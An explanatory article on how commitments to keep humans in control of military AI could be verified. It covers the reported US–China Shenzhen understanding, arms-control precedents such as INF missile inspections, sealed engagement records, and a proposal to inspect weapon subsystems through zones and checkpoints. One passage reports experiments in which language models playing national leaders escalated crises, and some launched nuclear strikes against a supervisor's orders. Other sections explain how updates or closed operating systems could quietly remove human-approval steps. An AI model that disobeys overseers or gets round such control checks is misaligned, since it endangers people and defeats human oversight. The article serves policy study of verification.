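# Verifying compliance with military AI commitments

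## Military AI commitments and what it means to verify them

Verifying a military AI commitment means finding out whether a state or company is keeping its promise to limit its use of artificial intelligence in war. Governments have made several such promises since 2023. Most concern human control, the requirement that a person makes, or can stop, the decision to use force, but governments disagree about what that involves. Companies that supply AI to armed forces have also drawn red lines, which are uses that their contracts or policies forbid to the customer. Arms control has decades of practice in checking promises about missiles and warheads, which inspectors can count, but very little with software. So far, governments have mostly made their AI promises without settling how anyone would check them.

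### The Shenzhen understanding

US President Donald Trump and Chinese leader Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed on a limit to military AI. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, a Reuters report published in The Straits Times, quotes him wording the limit in three ways. He said that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (SI, short for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI). He also said that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

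Those are three different promises. The first covers every military decision that AI makes, including how a supply convoy is routed. The second covers only major actions, and neither government has said what counts as major. A general could keep the third by approving the start of a campaign, even if software picked every target after that. *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, Bloomberg's report of the same interview, published in Mint, leads with the second version, which is probably the safest reading of what the US government thinks it agreed to.

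Beijing's account is vaguer. According to the state news agency Xinhua, as relayed in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should coordinate against the safety risks of AI and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The statement contains no military pledge, though he may well have had weapons in mind. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes both Bessent and Xinhua, and only Bessent's words mention armed force. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that the Chinese readout also included a general pledge of greater cooperation on AI. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" on 20 November, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of what they would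 look like, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply.

No text of the agreement had appeared by late November. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, written the week after Bessent's interview, reports that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. On the day of the talks, however, Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, did release a joint declaration in Shenzhen. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) says it commits the three countries to dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side had explained by 28 November how the military AI arrangement would work, which includes how anyone would monitor compliance.

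Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that unless the two governments define which decisions humans must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. The promise would then be formally kept, because a human was "involved" in every decision, even if nobody exercised much judgement.

### Models, agents and weapons

The word AI (or SI) covers several kinds of thing, and a promise about one of them can leave the others untouched.

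A model is a trained neural network, a program that turns an input, such as a drone's camera image or a written question, into an output through a very large number of simple calculations. The numbers that determine those calculations are called weights. Developers start with more or less random weights and run a training process that adjusts them gradually until the model produces the right outputs on example data. Two files with identical weights hold the same model, and changing the weights makes a different model. Much of the difficulty of inspecting AI arises because engineers can't work out what a model will do by reading its several billion weights, as they often can by reading ordinary code.

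A model acts only as part of a deployed agent, which also includes its instructions, tools, data, permissions and operators. A headquarters might use a model to summarise intercepted messages. The same model becomes part of a targeting system if it is given a different instruction, a feed of drone video and permission to send coordinates to an artillery battery. An inspector who examined only the model's weights would see no difference between the two uses.

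An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. It need not contain a large model, and many of the largest models are never used in weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross objects to autonomous weapons partly because they can be unpredictable in a way that a bullet is not, according to *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report published by the Los Angeles Times. Activists cited in the report say that armed drones able to strike on their own have already been used in some conflict zones, though not widely.

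Militaries use far more AI in the steps before a weapon is fired than in the weapon itself. Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, write in *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) that armed forces have used AI to plan strikes and find targets in Ukraine and the Middle East, and that US forces used it in their campaigns against Venezuela and Iran. A ban on autonomous weapons would not cover a system that proposes targets for an officer to approve. Bessent's first wording would cover it, but the officer's click to approve a target would be enough to comply.

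### The other commitments

The oldest of the current commitments is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. According to CNAS, 54 other countries support it. Its principles are not legally binding, and it gives outsiders no right to conduct inspections.

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The quote is from the White House, and an official Chinese summary made the same point, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. This seems the firmer of the two US–China understandings, because both governments wrote it down and it concerns a single, easily identified decision. Stokes and Remler say it still took a year of hard diplomacy. In May 2026,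 eighteen months after Lima, experts had yet to settle what implementation means in concrete terms, and Stokes and Remler were urging the two governments to move the subject to working level so that they could.

A wider group of states has met at a series of summits called REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain). At the Seoul summit in 2024, about 60 states, including the United States but not China, endorsed a modest "blueprint for action". The next summit, at A Coruña in Spain in February 2026, produced a more specific text with much less support. The Greek outlet Infocom, drawing on Reuters, reports that only 35 of the 85 countries present signed it, and that neither the United States nor China did. Its 20 non-binding principles affirm human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons and encourage clear chains of command, risk assessments, robust testing and training for operators. Under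 the principle closest to a verification clause, states are to share information about their national oversight arrangements where this is consistent with national security, but each state decides for itself when that condition is met.

Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research who advised on the process, said that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even in a non-binding document. Strained relations between the United States and its European allies also made some delegations hesitate, so opposition to the principles does not fully explain the fall in signatures.

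The only talks that could produce a treaty are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN-backed agreement that 128 countries have ratified. Its parties met in Geneva in November 2026. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had set that year as the deadline for launching negotiations on autonomous weapons, and seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed to launch them. The parties agreed instead to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement, while the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". Campaigners told the Los Angeles Times that most countries supported work toward a treaty, but the convention decides by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement. The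 campaigners mainly blamed Russia, but also the United States. Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, which would almost certainly include an international inspectorate.

Side by side, the five stand as follows.

| Commitment | Who accepted it | What they accepted | Provision for checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | United States and 54 others | Principles for responsible military use of AI | None |
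| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | United States and China | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | None |
| REAIM declaration, February 2026 | 35 states, without the United States or China | 20 principles, among them human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons | Voluntary sharing of information on national oversight |
| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | United States and China, on Washington's account | Human involvement in major military actions | None announced; no published text |
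| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, November 2026 | Parties to the convention | Two more years of work on a possible accord | No limits yet to check |

### What counts as verification

Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, told Reuters at A Coruña that governments face a prisoner's dilemma. Each might accept responsible limits if its rivals did the same, but none wants to hold back its own forces while a rival races ahead. A promise alone does little to change this, because a rival that intends to cheat will promise too. The situation could change if each side had a way to see what the other is doing.

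In arms control, verification means collecting information and judging from it whether a party is keeping a commitment. The inspected party is the state, ministry or company being examined. Collecting and judging can fail separately. Suppose inspectors prove that a swarm of drones attacked a radar station with no operator in contact. Whether that breaks the Shenzhen understanding depends on whether attacking one radar station counts as a "major military action", and more evidence about the drones won't settle that.

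Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which has published one of the few detailed inspection proposals, defines "AI verification" more narrowly, as determining whether a country's AI complies with the treaties that country has accepted. Read strictly, this definition would leave nothing to verify, since no treaty yet sets specific limits on military AI. The broader definition also covers political promises and company contracts, where the existing commitments are found.

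In software engineering, verification means checking that a program meets its specification, and the people who do it normally work for, or with, the program's builder. They might prove that a drone's control code never releases a weapon unless it has received an approval signal. That proof is useful, but it does not show a foreign government whether the drones in the field run this code, or whether a person sends the signal rather than another program. The Pentagon likewise uses the tests that US rules require before a weapon enters service to check its own equipment. An arms control inspector, by contrast, has to allow for the possibility that the builder wants the check to give a wrong result.

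Transparency is even looser. A government that publishes its policy on autonomous weapons, or describes its review procedures under the REAIM principles, chooses what to disclose. Published material becomes part of verification only when someone can check it against evidence the government did not select.

The US–China arrangements of September 2026 are an example of confidence-building. At their Washington summit, Trump and Xi set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a communication channel for AI incidents, as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reported from a White House fact sheet. Such measures aim to stop misunderstandings from turning into fights. Stokes and Remler give the example of an autonomous drone ship from one country colliding with a ship from the other. If the two navies can talk, they have a better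 chance of telling an accident from an attack. A channel can be valuable without inspections, and supporters of the talks are right not to wait for a verification regime before creating one, but each side will still have to decide whether to believe what the other tells it.

Enforcement begins with deciding what to do after verification has caught a party breaking a commitment. Stokes and Remler concede that Beijing has a poor record of complying with bilateral commitments and cite the 2015 deal on cybersecurity. A government can be quite sure that the other side has broken a commitment and still have no good response. An accused state could also veto a finding of non-compliance if a future accord under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons kept the convention's consensus rule for such findings.

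### How good a check has to be

No inspection regime catches everything, so negotiators need some idea of what is good enough. The usual reference point comes from Paul Nitze, who led the American side in the early 1980s talks on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. In 1988, when the Senate was considering the treaty that eventually followed, he told it that verification is effective if the United States could detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit.

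Nitze's standard allows inspectors to miss small violations. According to Asia Financial, the United States had 1,770 deployed nuclear warheads in 2024 and Russia had 1,710. If one of them hid a dozen more, its deployed total would grow by less than one per cent, which would hardly alter what either could do to the other. Inspectors who missed that dozen would still meet the standard, provided they would catch several hundred.

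Verification meets the time condition when D + R < B, where D is the time inspectors need to detect a violation, R is the time the other side needs to respond, and B is the time from the start of the violation until it yields a real military advantage. Suppose a secret missile programme needs 24 months to yield such an advantage. If inspectors would detect it within nine months and a response takes twelve, the total is 21 months, and the condition is met with only three months to spare.

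Software shortens B. If a fleet of drones waits for an operator's approval before firing, an update that removes the wait might reach every drone in a day, and an annual inspection would be useless for catching the change in time. But a force that has never trained without the approval step may not fight well without it, and its commanders may not trust weapons they have never tried in that mode. The necessary exercises would take time, and outsiders might notice them. B is therefore longer than the upload time. Optimists and sceptics about verification disagree about how much longer, and the answer probably varies from weapon to weapon.

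Nitze's test also fits some commitments better than others. It was designed with a military balance in mind, and an understanding about "major military actions" at least concerns something similar. The Red Cross, however, wants states to ensure that machines never make life-and-death decisions. Under a rule with that purpose, one unlawful killing is a serious breach even if it doesn't affect the military balance, and a verification regime that passed Nitze's test could miss it.

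Verification also aims to deter cheating by making states unsure that they can escape detection. CSET includes this aim when it defines a verification mechanism as a tool that works by "discouraging or detecting" illicit AI. Suppose a state gains G if its violation stays hidden and loses L if it is discovered, and the chance of discovery is p. On average, the state benefits from cheating as long as (1 − p) × G is greater than p × L, which means p is below G / (G + L). If L is three times G, a detection chance of just over one in four is enough to make cheating a loss on average. Repeated inspections also help, since a 10 per cent chance of finding a violation on each visit gives about a 65 per cent chance of finding it at least once in ten visits.

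That last figure assumes that each visit is an independent draw. A builder who knows where inspectors will look can hide the violation in the same blind spot every time, in which case ten visits are little more likely to find it than one. The calculation is also sensitive to L, the loss from exposure. If L is only a ninth of the gain from the violation, the required chance of detection rises to 90 per cent. Under a treaty with agreed definitions, L can include sanctions and the other side's release from its own obligations. But if the commitment is an oral understanding that only Washington has described in military terms, a government accused of breaking it can deny that it ever made such a promise.

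## What makes a commitment checkable

Inspectors can verify a commitment only if it makes a claim about a specific thing or event they can observe, and the evidence would look different if the claim were false. They can check "This hangar contains no armed drones" by searching the hangar, but they can't check "Our forces keep humans in control" until someone specifies what they would find if it were untrue.

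Negotiators sometimes narrow a commitment to what they can verify. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were discussing a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so a full ban needed inspectors on the ground. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, but the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the one category that required intrusive checks (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*).

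A commitment can also be so narrow that a state keeps it while defeating its purpose. Before the First World War, governments banned poison gas only when it was delivered by projectiles. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) point out in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that this technically allowed Germany to release chlorine from canisters at Ypres. Germany could have passed an inspection for gas shells that day while still using poison gas.

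### Five kinds of claim

Most claims a state might make about its military AI fall into five kinds, listed here roughly from easiest to hardest to verify.

The easiest claim to check is that an object lacks a particular component. An inspector needs access to the object only once and a way to recognise the component. Under New START, the US–Russian nuclear treaty that expired in February 2026, American inspectors in Russia used neutron detectors to confirm that objects were non-nuclear, according to *New radiation detectors developed at Sandia used for New START inspections* (2018). Checking that something is absent from a whole country is much harder. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds that an early system of international nuclear inspections, which focused on sites that states had declared, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones.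 The stronger system that followed has had no known major failure.

A state can also claim that a command path is closed, meaning that no order can travel from one part of a system to another. For example, it might say that its nuclear launch equipment accepts no input from any AI model. Inspectors would have to study the design and trace the connections, which requires more access than looking for a component. They would not have to assess the model's capabilities, but their finding would hold only until someone changed the connections.

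A claim that a use never occurred is about the past, for example that no drone attacked without an operator's approval during last year's campaign. There were a finite number of attacks, and each either had approval or didn't. But the inspected party holds most of the records, and inspectors must be convinced that it has handed over all of them.

It is harder to show that a system lacks a capability, meaning that it could not do the forbidden thing even if its owner wanted it to. A model that fails a test may lack the ability, or the inspected party may have set it up to fail. Some claims about capability are easy to check because they depend on a missing part (a drone with no explosive can't bomb anyone), but the next update can add abilities that depend on software.

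The claim that a behaviour never occurs is the hardest to verify, because it covers every future situation, including those nobody has thought of, and inspectors can run only a limited number of trials. It is also the closest to what many supporters of human control want, a guarantee that a machine will never decide on its own to kill.

This order does not always hold. Inspectors would find it easier to establish what happened in one well-filmed airstrike than to show that no computer in an army holds a particular program.

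### A drone with a removable approval step

The promise that no major military action will happen without a human is hard to check by inspecting a small attack drone. The drone carries a camera, a radio, an explosive charge and a computer. Its software finds vehicles in the camera image, sends a picture of each to an operator and waits for approval before it attacks. An update might remove the wait across a fleet in a day, and the drones would still look the same from the outside and contain the same parts.

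Before any inspection, negotiators have to deal with the undefined word "major", because an inspector looking at drones in a hangar cannot apply it. The simplest solution is to apply the rule to every armed drone above an agreed weight, whatever the size of the operation. This covers more than the two leaders promised, but it may also work better. Lamberth and Scharre find that in wartime, armies have generally complied more with complete bans than with rules that permit a weapon in some circumstances.

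"Involved" needs a definition too. If the parties agree that an operator must see and approve each target before the attack, the state that owns the drone could offer any of the five claims.

A state might claim that its drones lack a certain component, such as a chip capable of recognising vehicles. Inspectors could check this by opening a few drones. But a compliant drone needs such a chip to find vehicles for the operator, so the claim would be false even for a state that was keeping its promise. The claim would fit a stricter rule that required the operator to find the targets as well.

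A claim that a drone lacks the capability to attack without approval might be true when inspectors visit, but a later update that lets it do so would make the claim false. If "capability" includes what the drone could do after an update, the claim was already false during the visit.

The state might instead claim that the command path from the computer to the explosive is closed until an approval arrives. If the approval step is ordinary software, the update reopens the path and the inspection has achieved little. But the builder could put the step in a separate chip whose program nobody can rewrite, and wire the detonator through it. Someone would then have to open each drone and replace or bypass the chip to remove the approval requirement. Fifty technicians who needed half an hour per drone would take about two and a half working weeks to convert 10,000 drones. That is much longer than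 a day, but still far too quick for an annual inspection to catch.

Even then, the chip can confirm only that a valid approval code arrived. A program at headquarters could send the codes as easily as a person could.

Inspectors would need trials to check the claim that a drone never attacks without approval, but the army could update the software afterwards and fly a different version from the one they tested. Claims about the drone's capabilities have the same weakness. The claim that no drone attacked without approval last year is less vulnerable to this problem because an update can't change what happened, although it could change what the drone records in its log. A state that wanted to be believed would therefore do best to combine a hardware approval step with records of use that it couldn't secretly alter.

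### How inspectors told two missiles apart

Arms control inspectors have faced a similar problem in distinguishing banned missiles from permitted ones that looked the same from outside. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. It therefore banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which could fly 10,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union planned to convert some SS-20 bases into SS-25 bases. Because the SS-25 sat in a sealed canister on its launcher, American negotiators worried that some canisters would contain SS-20s.

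Accounts differ on how alike the SS-20 and SS-25 missiles were. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) call them "externally identical" in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. The Federation of American Scientists' history of the inspections, *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, reports that they had similar first stages and canisters of similar size and weight, but that the SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three, and their second stages differed in length by 20 centimetres. Soviet negotiators described the missiles they meant to keep building as "outwardly similar, but not interchangeable" with the SS-20. The second account is more detailed and more convincing, and it implies that the difficulty came from the closed canisters rather than from the missiles themselves.

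The negotiators found that an instrument could tell the missiles apart through the canister wall, because nuclear warheads give off neutrons and an SS-20 carried three warheads while an SS-25 carried one. According to a companion account, the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, an American team visited one base of each type in the summer of 1989 and measured the neutrons coming from the canisters. Soviet escorts confirmed the readings on the spot, and these became the benchmark.

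On later visits, inspectors set up their detector outside each canister while the escorts watched, and both sides recorded the data. If the reading came within 50 per cent of the benchmark, the missile passed. If it didn't, the Soviet side had to open the canister. Even this wide margin could distinguish three warheads from one, because three would produce a reading about 200 per cent higher if each gave off about the same number of neutrons. After all the measurements, the inspectors could still choose one canister at random and have it opened. This presumably helped guard against an SS-20 fitted with a single warhead, which might have passed the neutron test.

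American inspectors stayed year-round at the missile plant in Votkinsk, where they could weigh and measure the railcars that left and produce an image of the missile inside. They could also look inside eight randomly chosen canisters a year. If the plant had shipped 80 missiles in a year and ten were disguised SS-20s, those eight checks would have had about a 67 per cent chance of exposing at least one, even without the other measurements.

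The inspected side needed to check the neutron detector, because it might also collect secrets. Under the two governments' *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions*, the inspecting side brought in three detectors and the inspected side chose one to buy and study. The inspected side could also partly dismantle the other two, as long as it did not damage them. Between inspections, the detectors stayed in tamper-proof containers, in a store that neither side could open alone.

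Good instruments did not prevent disputes. In March 1990 a missile left Votkinsk by rail, an episode that Lifflander (2015) describes in The Moscow Times as a rare low point in the treaty's implementation.

An SS-25 that passed inspection was still an SS-25 the next day. To cheat afterwards, the Soviet Union would have had to bring in another missile, which satellites might have spotted because of its size. Inspectors would have no such assurance about the drone unless its approval step were part of the hardware, because software can be changed after an inspection.

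### Distinguishability and integration

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe use two variables to explain why some technologies are easier to control than others. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. Integration is how deeply the technology is embedded in civilian life. Inspectors have to look more closely when a technology is hard to distinguish. If it is also highly integrated, they have to enter factories and laboratories unrelated to weapons, which exposes secrets there.

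Daley contrasts missile silos with fermenters. A silo is large, stays in one place and is hard to disguise for long. A fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may be full of legitimate trade secrets. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing inspection system. Daley attributes this partly to politics, including disputes over commercial confidentiality and export controls, but says the nature of the equipment made the politics harder. He places the large computing clusters that companies use to train AI models somewhere between the silo and the fermenter. They are big and use a lot of power, but the same cluster can run research for a hospital or an army.

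A drone carrying an explosive charge is fairly easy to check by these measures, because it is plainly a weapon and few civilians own one. Its target-recognition model is hard to check, because much the same model could count cars for a traffic department. A limit on armed drones would therefore be easier to verify than a limit on the models inside them.

A promise of human control is also hard to verify for a reason the two variables don't fully capture. The inspector already knows that the drone is military and has to tell a permitted military use from a forbidden one. Even if weapons were perfectly distinguishable from civilian goods in Vaynman and Volpe's sense, the inspector might still be unable to see the approval step.

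### The argument that AI gives off no comparable signal

Fujimoto and Benz, of the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, use the INF case to argue that arms control is unprepared for military AI. Their premise is that an agreement depends on each side being able to verify that the other is adequately reducing the risk. This holds for many high-stakes limits, but not for every successful one. Lamberth and Scharre note that the bans on cluster munitions and anti-personnel mines require openness about destroying stockpiles but not formal inspections.

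Fujimoto and Benz argue that nuclear verification worked because it relied on physical measurements, which trained experts could validate independently against objective standards. The neutron readings fit this description fairly well, but negotiators had to agree on the 50 per cent margin, which physics did not determine. In 1963 the two governments had the same seismology and still disagreed about how many inspections were enough. Past verification was objective partly because diplomats agreed on standards, so AI verification might gain some of that objectivity over time.

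The argument depends mostly on its next premise, that AI has no analogous method for detecting harmful outcomes before they happen. Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations, but Fujimoto and Benz judge that it can't yet produce conclusive evidence that experts would universally accept. They also cite experiments in which language models played national leaders in simulated crises. Rivera and colleagues (2024) tested five models, including GPT-4, and all of them escalated. Xu and colleagues (2025) found similar results with twelve newer models, some of which launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. A government can hardly assure a rival that its model will behave as promised if it isn't sure the model will obey orders.

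Under this premise, AI must pass a much harder test than the missiles did. Inspectors used a neutron detector to check whether a canister held one warhead or three, not to predict whether a Soviet commander would fire. Fujimoto and Benz compare a claim about a missile's components, which is easy to check, with a claim about a model's future behaviour, which is very hard to check. But inspectors can also examine an AI system's physical parts, such as its chips, radios and wiring. The simulated models could disobey because the experimenters had given them a way to launch. If no command path runs from the model to the launcher, a disobedient model could not fire, though it could still give bad advice.

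But their pessimism is justified for systems like the drone when the approval step is software. The compliant and non-compliant versions then have the same chips, radio and wiring, so a detector has no physical difference to find. Such systems are probably the cheapest kind to build.

They also compare AI with biological weapons, where they think many different parties, widespread research skills and dual-use technology have blocked verification for decades. They expect military AI to be worse because software is intangible, changes quickly and passes through complicated supply chains. They still want AI researchers to develop verification tools with arms control experts. They also suggest limiting the computing power used for military AI, on the hypothesis that computing power tracks danger more closely in military systems than in AI generally. Nobody has yet confirmed this, and the drone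 is an awkward case for it because removing the human takes no extra computing power.

### Checking what outsiders can see

Lamberth and Scharre accept that a "smart" weapon may look just like a "dumb" one. They propose four ways to address this problem, three of which involve checking something easier to observe than the weapon's software.

States could limit physical characteristics such as size, weight, range and payload. If governments fear swarms of small drones that hunt people, they could ban all small armed drones, whether or not the drones make their own decisions. Cold War treaties did this when they banned or limited whole classes of missile instead of only those with nuclear warheads. Inspectors would then look for a component, which is the easiest thing to verify. But armies would also have to give up small armed drones that a human controls, and an army that finds these useful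 is unlikely to agree. The ban would also not cover software that selects targets for larger weapons, which are already in service.

Another approach regulates behaviour that other states can watch. Autonomous warships might have to keep a certain distance from other vessels, for example, or signal clearly before they use force. A rival navy can see whether they do without knowing how the software works. But a ship that has behaved well for years can behave differently after an update. Many decisions also involve no behaviour that other states can watch. Lamberth and Scharre give the example of AI in nuclear command and control. Even an observer who sees a missile strike usually can't tell whether a person chose the target.

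States could also restrict the specialised chips that developers need to train large models. Chips are physical objects that pass through a few factories, so inspectors can count them. Restrictions come too late for a model that already exists, because running a model takes far less computing power than training it, and copies spread easily.

The remaining option, and the most direct, is to let inspectors examine the software itself. This would expose weaknesses that a rival could exploit, so the CSET proposal opens only parts of a weapon to inspection. As with the drone, a state could also update the software once the inspectors had left. Lamberth and Scharre suggest that monitoring devices inside the weapon could alert inspectors to any change in its software, or that the builder could fix the approved program in hardware, as in the drone's separate approval chip.

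Both remedies have drawbacks. An army may have good reasons to update its software just before a war, and the resulting alert could convince its enemy that it was abandoning the agreement. A monitoring device would also have to distinguish a harmless repair from the removal of the approval step, or inspectors would receive too many alerts to investigate. Building the program permanently into a chip avoids these alerts but makes mistakes harder to correct, and inspectors must still establish that every drone contains the chip they examined. The same authors consider intrusive inspection a weak option until states can deal with updates.

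### Sealed records of each engagement

In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, two physicists who work on arms control, proposed that states keep evidence of human control each time they use a weapon, rather than try to prove what the weapon would do. The evidence stays secret unless someone questions the attack. A cryptographic hash, which is a short fingerprint computed from a file, reveals later edits because changing even one character of the file produces a different hash. Anyone with the file can recompute the hash, but nobody can work back from the hash to the file.

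Applied to the drone, the scheme would run roughly like this:

1. The control station records the picture the operator saw, the operator's decision and the time of each.
2. A computer calculates the hash of this record.
3. The state sends the hash to an international treaty organisation, which stores it with the date and learns nothing about the attack's content.
4. The state keeps the full record in its own archive.
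5. If another party later challenges the attack, the state shows the record to inspectors, who recompute the hash and compare it with the one on file.

A match between a record and its hash proves that nobody has altered the record since the state deposited the hash. A state that attacked without a human operator therefore couldn't invent one after being accused. The method needs no access to the drone's software, so software updates matter much less. The records can also show how much attention operators paid. If one operator approved 400 targets in an hour, each took nine seconds on average. Inspectors could report that figure, but the parties would still have to decide whether nine seconds counts as human control.

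However, a hash does not show that the record was true to begin with. A program could generate a false approval during the attack and hash it within a second. Secure hardware at the control station, or a code that only the operator holds, would make this harder, but the operator could be ordered to hand over the code.

A state could also leave an attack out altogether. The treaty organisation can compare records only with attacks it knows about, so it depends on wreckage, witnesses, satellite images or the victim's account. When such evidence turns up, a missing hash is suspicious, and the state has to explain it. This check works best for large strikes on a country able to document them, and badly for a single drone over a remote battlefield, where both armies are jamming radio signals and a record may be missing for innocent reasons.

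## Partial inspection of a weapon: the CSET proposal

Unlike sealed engagement records, the proposal that CSET published in February 2021 would require inspectors to read a weapon's software, but only the small part that bears on the rule. In *AI Verification*, Matthew Mittelsteadt (2021) argues that an inspector could find out, without seeing most of a drone's code, whether an AI can fire the drone's weapon. Mittelsteadt, then a fellow at Syracuse University's Institute for Security Policy and Law, calls the report "a list of possibilities, not answers". He wrote it for policymakers and expected engineers to rework his ideas.

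### Two questions about a drone

Mittelsteadt asks whether a machine such as a military drone contains AI and, if so, which functions that AI could command. He does not ask whether the AI works well or whether its makers tested it thoroughly. His questions are about components and command paths, the two easiest kinds of claim to check. They also fit the most popular proposals for regulation, including the rule that a human must make every decision to use force. He calls the decision to use force a critical function, meaning one that regulators think a human should control instead of an AI.

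He names three obstacles: complexity, invisibility and secrecy. A drone's code is long and partly produced by machine learning, so an inspector could look at a violation without recognising it. AI leaves no visible mark on a machine, and no standard set of components identifies it, because each system combines its own sensors, radio links and chips. Governments and companies that compete over AI guard their algorithms closely, and many won't disclose which of their systems use AI.

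Many experts concluded that partial inspection could not work, because any unexamined part of a drone could hide a program that controls the weapon. Inspectors would therefore have to see everything, which no army is likely to allow. Even if an army did, the inspectors would face a mass of code that nobody can interpret.

Mittelsteadt answers that a drone is a collection of subsystems, such as navigation, communications, targeting and firing, each often running its own algorithms. He compares it to an iPhone, which contains an AI (Siri) but also a flashlight app that doesn't use AI. Apple would be much more willing to show an inspector the flashlight's code than the whole phone's. An AI elsewhere in the drone matters to the rule only if its instructions can reach the weapon, so inspectors can examine the routes to the weapon instead of searching the whole machine.

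### Zones and checkpoints

The scheme divides the drone into two kinds of zone. A quarantine zone stays closed, and inspectors presume it contains AI, whether or not it does. A verification zone is open, so inspectors can read its code or examine its hardware and see where its instructions come from.

The proposal relies mainly on the presumption that every quarantine zone contains an AI. The owner therefore gains nothing by hiding one there, and nobody has to interpret a neural network, which removes much of the complexity.

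In Mittelsteadt's main example, an inspector wants to confirm that an armed drone can't use force without a human. The inspection would go roughly like this:

1. The parties agree which subsystems carry out the use of force. In this drone it is the one that releases the weapon.
2. The owner opens that subsystem as a verification zone and declares others, such as fuel management, to be quarantine zones.
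3. The inspector checks whether the weapon-release subsystem itself contains AI.
4. The inspector traces every input to it back to the sender.
5. If a controlling instruction can come from a quarantine zone, the inspector can't certify the drone. If all such instructions come from open, AI-free zones and begin with a human, the drone passes.

A drone that fails the last step may still comply with the rule, because its owner may have closed off a harmless subsystem that sends commands to the weapon. The owner then has to open that subsystem or redesign the drone, so the burden of proof falls on the party that knows the design.

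Engineers can separate the zones physically with an air gap, which means leaving no connection between them, or they can install a verification checkpoint, an interface through which every instruction to the zone must pass. The checkpoint authenticates the sender and blocks instructions from anyone without permission. Its code could be short enough for an inspector to understand, but sending everything through one point may slow the drone down.

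Some checkpoints would give different senders different permissions. Mittelsteadt calls these centaur checkpoints, presumably because they mix human and machine control. In his example, an AI in a quarantine zone is allowed to send target coordinates to the weapon, but the checkpoint stops it from sending the command to fire.

The weak point is the operating system, which allocates memory and processor time to other programs. Mittelsteadt expects states to keep it closed to inspectors and accepts this. On most computers, however, the operating system can change the memory of any program it runs. If the checkpoint is one of those programs, a closed operating system could switch it off or give it a forged approval, and an inspector who had read all of the checkpoint's code wouldn't know.

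His own rule deals with this if inspectors apply it strictly. A closed operating system belongs in a quarantine zone, so inspectors must presume that AI can control anything the system commands, and a checkpoint that depends on such a system cannot pass. The checkpoint needs a separate processor with simple, open software, much like the approval chip in the small attack drone discussed earlier, or possibly a small open program that runs beneath the operating system and limits its powers. Inspectors would have to examine that program with great care.

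Few existing weapons are likely to meet this condition. Mittelsteadt concedes that many are too interconnected to divide neatly and expects states to introduce the zones gradually, as they design new systems. He points out that the United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 and was still destroying its chemical weapons in 2021, with a target date of 2023 for finishing. The example shows that states sometimes accept slow and expensive changes, but destroying weapons a state has given up is different from redesigning weapons its army means to use.

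Openness also weakens security. A rival who has read the checkpoint's code knows where to attack it, either to forge approvals or to block real ones and leave the drone useless. Mittelsteadt says that states may have to accept some loss of cybersecurity in exchange for arms control. The loss may be limited, since a good authentication scheme stays secure when its design is public, provided the keys remain secret. He also assumes that states will keep their most sensitive technology out of any zone they know inspectors will see. A simple release circuit seems well suited to such a zone.

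### When a closed AI picks the target

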